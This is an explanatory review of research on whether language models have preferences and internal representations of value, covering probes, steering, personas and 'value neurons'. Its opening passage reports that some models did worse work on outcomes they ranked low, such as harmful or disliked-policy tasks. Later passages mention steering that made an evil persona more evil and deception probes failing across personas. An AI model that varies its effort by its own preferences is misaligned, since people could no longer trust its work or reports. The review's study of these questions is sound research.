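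The harmful outcomes complicate the conclusion that models' preferences don't affect their effort. These outcomes included research on biological weapons aimed at ethnic groups, which developers have probably trained models to avoid supporting. Models that didn't refuse produced worse work, so an outcome in the prompt can affect their effort. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* also reports one significant result at the largest differences in utility. It came entirely from the policy questions and appeared to reflect worse work for disliked policies, not better work for favoured ones. Models may therefore put less effort into outcomes they rank very low without putting more into outcomes they rank high. One data point is weak evidence for this, and a trained reluctance to help with harm would produce much the same pattern.

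Zhou and Ackerman left out the most advanced models because of the cost, so the result may not hold for those models. They also cite research in which models endorsed a position and then acted inconsistently with it. Benchmarks of agents' values, such as Agent-ValueBench, therefore can't rely on a model's answers in conversation to show what it does during a task.

### Acquired preferences or desires

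Heylighen's view fits much of this evidence. He holds that language models have acquired preferences from human text but have no inherent values, because they don't produce and maintain themselves. If models absorb their rankings from text, different models should have similar rankings. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities do become more similar as the models get larger, and they suspect this is because the training data overlaps. It would also be unsurprising if such a ranking shaped a model's answers without making it work harder for anything.

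But Slama and colleagues suggest that the incentive effect may be missing because training models to be helpful overwhelms their other preferences, so that they try to serve the user whoever benefits. If so, those preferences could still affect behaviour where being helpful does not clearly determine what to do. These experiments also could not confirm that models lack inherent values in Heylighen's sense. Even if a model wrote much better essays when pandas benefited, it would still not maintain itself, so he could still call its preference acquired.

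The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some systems built from language models have desires. Their argument is about language agents, which combine a language model with a written memory and a routine for making plans. In a 2023 simulation, researchers placed 25 such agents in a virtual town and gave one the aim of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited other agents, who passed the news on, and several turned up at the right time.

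Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply two common theories of desire to agents like these. On a dispositional theory, wanting a party means being disposed to do what one believes will bring it about. On a representational theory, it means having an internal representation of the party that plays the right role in causing action. The agent in the town arguably meets both conditions. Its memory contains a description of the party, its planning routine uses that description to choose the next step, and it can combine the aim with what it has learned about the other agents.

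The experiments above mostly don't test this argument. Zhou and Ackerman gave models a single writing task, with no lasting memory or plan. Slama and colleagues did use agents with tools, but they tested how the underlying model ranked recipients, not an aim the agent had stored and was pursuing. A language agent could be indifferent to that ranking and still desire whatever its memory describes as its aim.

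The plea for effort is more relevant, because words in a prompt changed the models' work far more than their fitted utilities did, and an aim stored in memory reaches the model as words in a prompt. This helps explain how a language agent can pursue an aim that the underlying model shows no sign of caring about. It also lets a sceptic say that the agent is following a stored instruction and wants nothing.

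The evidence on framing is a problem especially for the dispositional theory. If an agent shares money when the prompt describes a game and keeps it when the prompt describes a currency trade, it is unclear which disposition counts as its desire. Some dependence on context is compatible with having desires, since people also behave differently at work and at home, but a switch from the third person to the first is a very small change of context.

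Whether an agent uses a stored aim as a standard matters more for values, as defined here, than whether the aim should be called a desire. A tester could let a language agent plan a party at a café, then add to its memory that all the guests have moved to another town. An agent that was only working through its list would still decorate the café, while one that judged its steps by whether they led to a party with guests would change the plan. The tester could then replace the aim and check whether the agent's ranking of new options changed to match. If it did, the standard would belong to the agent as a whole, including its memory, even if the language model had no stable ranking of its own.

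## Whether language models represent value internally

A language model's answers can follow a ranking even if no part of the model evaluates the options. Researchers examine and alter the model's internal activity to find out whether an evaluation produces the answers.

### Probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with publicly available weights, has 62 layers, each with 5,376 activations per token.

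A linear probe is a formula that turns these activations into one score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x's are the activations. The researcher chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the scores match something already measured. Suppose there are only two activations, with weights 1 and −2, and b is 0. A task with activations 3 and 1 scores 1, and a task with activations 2 and 2 scores −2.

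An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may never use it. Steering tests whether it does by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations while the model is running. Adding 1 and −2 to the second task's activations changes them to 3 and 0, which raises its score from −2 to 3. This addition always raises the score, so researchers look for a change in the model's behavior as evidence that it uses the information.

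### A direction that predicts choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used both methods to look for evaluative representations in Gemma and a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. An evaluative representation is an internal state that encodes how favourable something is to the model. A mind can represent ice cream as cold, which describes it, or as good, which evaluates it.

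They had each model repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete and fitted utilities to the choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. These choices determined what the model did next, so they are closer to behaviour than a stated preference for receiving a pet parrot. The researchers then showed the model each task alone and trained a probe to predict the task's utility from the activations around the end of the user's message.

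For tasks the probe had not been trained on, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

A probe could predict a model's choices just by recognising the topic, for example if the model usually picks mathematics problems. To check for this, Gilg and colleagues trained similar probes on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into numbers representing its content. These probes predicted both models' utilities less accurately than the original probes did, and the gap widened on unfamiliar topics. The comparison is imperfect because the encoder probes were trained on the same utilities and may also have picked up some evaluation.

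Better evidence comes from keeping the task the same and changing the model's tastes. When a prompt told the model that it adored or hated cheese, both its choices among cheese-related tasks and the probe's scores changed. Across several subjects, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. In a finer test, two ten-sentence biographies differed only in whether one sentence expressed a liking or a dislike for something. The task matching that sentence ranked first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. A probe that only recognised topics would be unlikely to follow these changes so closely.

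### The sign flip under an evil persona

Language models can also play characters, or personas, with almost entirely different tastes. By default, a chatbot plays a helpful persona that Gilg and colleagues call the Assistant. They also prompted Gemma to play an evil persona, a man who enjoys cruelty and is disgusted by constructive tasks.

They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and added a ready-written reply that carried out each request. They then took the probe's score at the end of the reply. The table shows the average score for the harmful version minus the score for the harmless one:

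| Probe trained on | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| The text encoder's output | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the probe on Gemma's activations scored harmful tasks higher. The encoder's difference also moved towards zero, by about 2.2, so the wording of the conversation may explain part of the change. But Gemma's difference moved by about 5.7 and changed sign. A third persona, which claims to have experiences, shrank Gemma's difference without reversing it, so adding a persona prompt isn't enough to reverse it.

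The sign flipped cleanly only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's request, and at both points in Qwen, the difference shrank without changing sign. In another test, where the prompt contained an order to lie and the probes compared true statements with false ones, the encoder's scores reversed. A change of sign can therefore come from the text alone, so the evidence for an evaluation is the contrast between Gemma and the encoder in this one setting.

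### Steering a choice between tasks

To test whether the direction defined by the probe's weights affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracted it from those on the other's. At layer 23 of Gemma, they scaled the direction to 6 per cent of the activations' average size. Gemma then chose a task about 99 per cent of the time when they added the direction on that task's tokens and about 1 per cent of the time when they subtracted it. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

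The researchers chose layer 23 using 50 preliminary pairs of tasks, then measured the effect on 150 pairs, only two of which had been in the first set. They extended the range of strengths to 6 per cent after seeing the results, so the exact figures are exploratory, but the effect is so large that this hardly matters.

The choice of layer matters more. An earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used a direction from layer 31. Steering with it changed the probability of a choice by only about 17 per cent, on pairs where Gemma's preference was already weak. In the later experiments, steering worked best between layers 17 and 26, which probably explains much of the difference between the results.

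Steering didn't work in Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, the largest swing was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, and much stronger steering didn't help. Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, which may make this kind of steering less effective. Until a better method succeeds, the evidence from Qwen shows only that its activations contain information about its preferences.

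Even in Gemma, the direction isn't necessary for making choices. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from every token, 98 to 99 per cent of Gemma's choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed more of them, leaving 75 to 97 per cent the same. They think the simplest explanation is that many other directions also contribute to the choice. They therefore claim to have found one direction that predicts and controls preferences, not the only one.

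Gemma's direction does well on Butlin's conditions for an evaluation, since it picks out a task and motivates choosing it. Another experiment tested his tentative further condition, that an evaluation should feed into more processing. The researchers took activations from the end of a prompt that listed the tasks in reverse order and pasted them into the original prompt, which flipped Gemma's choice in 57 per cent of cases. Replacing one layer at a time flipped the choice more than half the time only in layers 28 to 34, which come after the layers where steering works best. Gemma therefore seems to evaluate the tasks first and settle on a choice later. Butlin supervised the study, which probably explains why the experiments suit his conditions.

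### Whose preferences they are

It is unclear whose preferences a direction represents if it can favour harmless tasks for the Assistant and harmful ones for the evil persona. Gilg and colleagues applied the probe they had trained on the Assistant to six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a contrarian. For all six, the probe predicted the persona's utilities better than the Assistant's own utilities did, which suggests that it captures more than the Assistant's preferences.

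The result for the evil persona is the most striking but also the weakest. The persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's and at +0.24 with the probe's predictions. The probe did better, but its predictions account for only about 6 per cent of the variation. In the earlier report, the predictions of a probe trained on the default persona correlated at −0.16 with the preferences of a sadistic persona with the same name. The two studies used different sets of tasks and took activations from slightly different places, so the result for this persona may depend on such details.

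Steering gave a clearer result. Steering the model along the Assistant's direction raised its chance of choosing a task from about 5 per cent to 95 per cent, averaged over the six personas. It could make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, which is evidence against the direction only making the model follow its persona prompt more closely. But in open conversation, the same steering made the evil persona more evil, while the Assistant stayed at the bottom of the evilness scale. The direction therefore doesn't represent a fixed set of preferences.

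One theory is that a single hidden agent plays all the personas. If the Assistant were that agent, a probe trained on one persona and applied to another should make errors that lean towards the Assistant's preferences. Gilg and colleagues found that in 28 of 30 combinations, the predictions resembled the preferences of the persona used in training. After they allowed for both personas in each combination, the predictions resembled the mathematician persona's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's. This is good evidence that the Assistant isn't the hidden agent. But the test compared only seven sets of preferences, so it could have missed a hidden agent whose preferences were unlike any of them.

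Alternatively, each persona may represent value in its own way. When the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, instead of just prompting it, neither persona's probe worked on the other (the correlation was −0.10 for the Assistant's probe on the sadist and +0.05 for the reverse). Yet a probe trained on a smaller Llama model beat the baseline for all eleven personas that other researchers had trained into it, although this result uses the best layer for each persona. The failure could therefore be due to Qwen, the training, or how extreme the sadist is.

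The results from Gemma best fit a third possibility, that personas share some machinery for evaluating things but supply different standards. Suppose the corridor robot keeps its forecasts in one part of its memory. On weekdays an engineer loads a reward for deliveries, and on Sundays a reward for staying charged. Altering the stored forecasts would change which way the robot steps on any day, but that part of memory doesn't by itself make the robot favour deliveries or charging. The values belong to the robot with a particular reward loaded, and a language model's values would similarly belong to the model while it plays a particular persona.

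*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* suggests how internal representations of value could arise. A probe on a version of Gemma trained only to predict text still predicted the finished model's preferences, with a correlation of 0.63. To continue texts by many different people, a model may need to represent what each of them would want. The paper also offers a less interesting explanation, that the text-trained model represents only complex descriptions that happen to correlate with value. Similarly, an animal could represent that an action leads to food without that representation making it want the food.

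Results from testing a model's Assistant persona may not hold for its other personas. Gilg and colleagues warn that a probe trained to detect deception in one persona may fail when the model plays another. They also suggest that if welfare requires broadly consistent preferences, personas are better candidates for having it than models.

A persona created by a prompt may last for only one conversation, and Gemma's choices in these experiments ended with a single task. The direction guides those choices, but nobody has shown that it serves a goal that lasts beyond them. Researchers could test this by repeating Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition and steering the words that describe what the sponsor will fund. If Gemma then wrote better essays, the direction would link an outcome to the effort Gemma makes to achieve it. If steering could change only which task Gemma picks, the direction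 would be more like a taste than a goal.

### A shared dimension for good and true

Gilg and colleagues trained the probe only on tasks, but it also scored true statements higher than false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. The Assistant may prefer saying true things, in which case the probe is still measuring preference.

Language models may represent value together with sentiment and truth. Yi-Long Lu and co-authors (2025) recorded the activations of Qwen2.5-14B while it made value judgements and found a single dominant dimension, which they call the Valence-Assent Axis. "Valence" means how good or bad something seems, and "assent" means accepting a claim as true. Steering the model along this axis changed its answers about value, sentiment and truth. It also led the model to produce reasons that fitted its new answers, even when this made the reasoning less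 accurate.

If the two kinds of judgement share a dimension, a high score could mean that something is good, that it is true, or that the model is inclined to go along with it. That would make it harder to separate beliefs from preferences, as Yamin and colleagues tried to do. Sharing a dimension would also be a bad design for an agent. A robot that thought its charger was more likely to work because it wanted to recharge would eventually rely on a broken charger and run out of power.

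Language models may process good and bad outcomes in different layers. *Negative Before Positive*, a study of emotional content in open models, reports that the processing of negative outcomes is concentrated in early layers, while the processing of positive outcomes peaks in middle to late ones. Both could still feed into one dimension later on, but a researcher who probes a single layer might capture one kind of evaluation better than the other.

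### Neurons that forecast success

Xu and colleagues looked for value in the reinforcement-learning sense, which they define as the chance that a model partway through a problem will reach a correct final answer. They used temporal-difference learning to train a small neural network, which is more flexible than a linear probe, to predict this value from the model's activations. They then discarded the inputs with the smallest weights and found that the network could predict success about equally well with fewer than 1 per cent of its inputs. They call the remaining inputs "value neurons", although each is one number in the list of activations.

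To measure accuracy, they used the probability that a question the model goes on to answer correctly gets a higher score than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages for four models and two sets of questions, before the model has written anything:

| Method of predicting success | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Linear probe on all the activations | 0.60 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
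| Asking the model how confident it is | 0.52 |

Value neurons predicted success best on average, but only slightly better than the question's length did. In the smallest model, length was the better predictor on both sets of questions. The early forecast may therefore reflect little more than how hard a question looks. In a separate test on mathematics problems, accuracy was mostly above 0.8 by the end of the answer.

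A second group, which Xu and colleagues call "dopamine neurons", tracks changes in the chance of success. The researchers divided each answer into paragraphs and had the model finish the problem several times from the end of each one. If eight of ten attempts succeed when they start just before a paragraph, and three of ten succeed when they start just after it, that paragraph has a temporal-difference error of about −0.5, assuming almost no discounting. A probe could predict these errors using a small share of the neurons.

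In some examples, the activity of a single neuron peaked when the model found a crucial step and dropped when it made a mistake. The overall pattern was weaker. In one model, the correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged 0.28 across all layers, even though the researchers had kept only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. Still, the signal improved results on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Three models wrote four versions of each paragraph and continued with the one the probe scored highest. They solved an average of 72.3 per cent of the problems, compared with 66.1 per cent when they continued with a random version.

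### Silencing the value neurons

To find out whether a model needs its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent of them to zero in one layer at a time. The model, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B, normally solves 75.2 per cent of the problems in MATH500. The table compares its accuracy after they silenced the same number of neurons chosen in different ways:

| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Neurons that best predict the next token | Neurons picked by a standard pruning method |
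|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

The drop in accuracy to 1.2 per cent is a reason to doubt that the value neurons only forecast success. A model that lost its forecasts might stop rechecking doubtful steps and make more mistakes, but it should still be able to solve easy problems. Such a large drop suggests that the neurons also carry something the model needs to reason, or even to write coherently.

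Xu and colleagues offer evidence that the damage is specific to reasoning. Silencing the value neurons in layer 2 lowered scores on three reasoning tests by 16 to 40 percentage points, but changed scores on two factual recall tests by less than 4 points. Differences in answer length could also produce this pattern. If silencing gave the model a 0.5 per cent chance at each token of an error that made its answer wrong, it would complete a 200-token solution without such an error only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 99.5 per cent for a one-token answer.

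The researchers mention two other confounds. A probe trained on different answers from the same model might select different neurons. Some of the selected neurons may also have unusually large activations, so setting them to zero could disrupt the model regardless of what they represent. A comparison in layer 2 partly addresses the second problem. Silencing four kinds of component known to be unusually influential lowered accuracy by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for value neurons. But this doesn't show how many value neurons also have large activations.

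Xu and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary, although they claim in their conclusion that the experiments confirm a specific link to reward. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication but don't report its results. They haven't tested models with more than 32 billion parameters.

### Forecasting success without caring about it

If later work removed all these doubts and showed that the value neurons only forecast success, the model would have value prediction in the technical sense, with correctness as the reward. But it would not necessarily care about being correct, just as a student can know they are about to fail an exam and not mind.

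Xu and colleagues chose correctness as the reward when they trained the probe, but they could have trained another to predict the answer's length. Many of the value neurons exist before reinforcement learning has rewarded the model for correct answers. When the researchers compared the original Qwen-2.5-7B with two versions trained further with reinforcement learning, the top 1 per cent of neurons overlapped by 28 to 29 per cent, against 0.5 per cent expected by chance. Training on text alone may teach a model to represent whether reasoning is going well, because that helps it predict what comes next.

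Raising or lowering the forecast slightly would be a better test than silencing the neurons. If the model uses the forecast, lowering it should make the model recheck its work or try another method, and raising it should make the model stop sooner. Xu and colleagues suggest steering these neurons as a next step.

Even a model that passed might be using the forecast only because correct answers usually serve its task. To check, a tester could ask it for a convincing wrong answer to put in a multiple-choice quiz, then see whether the neurons still tracked the answer's correctness or instead tracked how well it suited the quiz. The second result would mean that their activity depended on the model's current goal, as the preference direction did when a prompt changed what Gemma was supposed to like.
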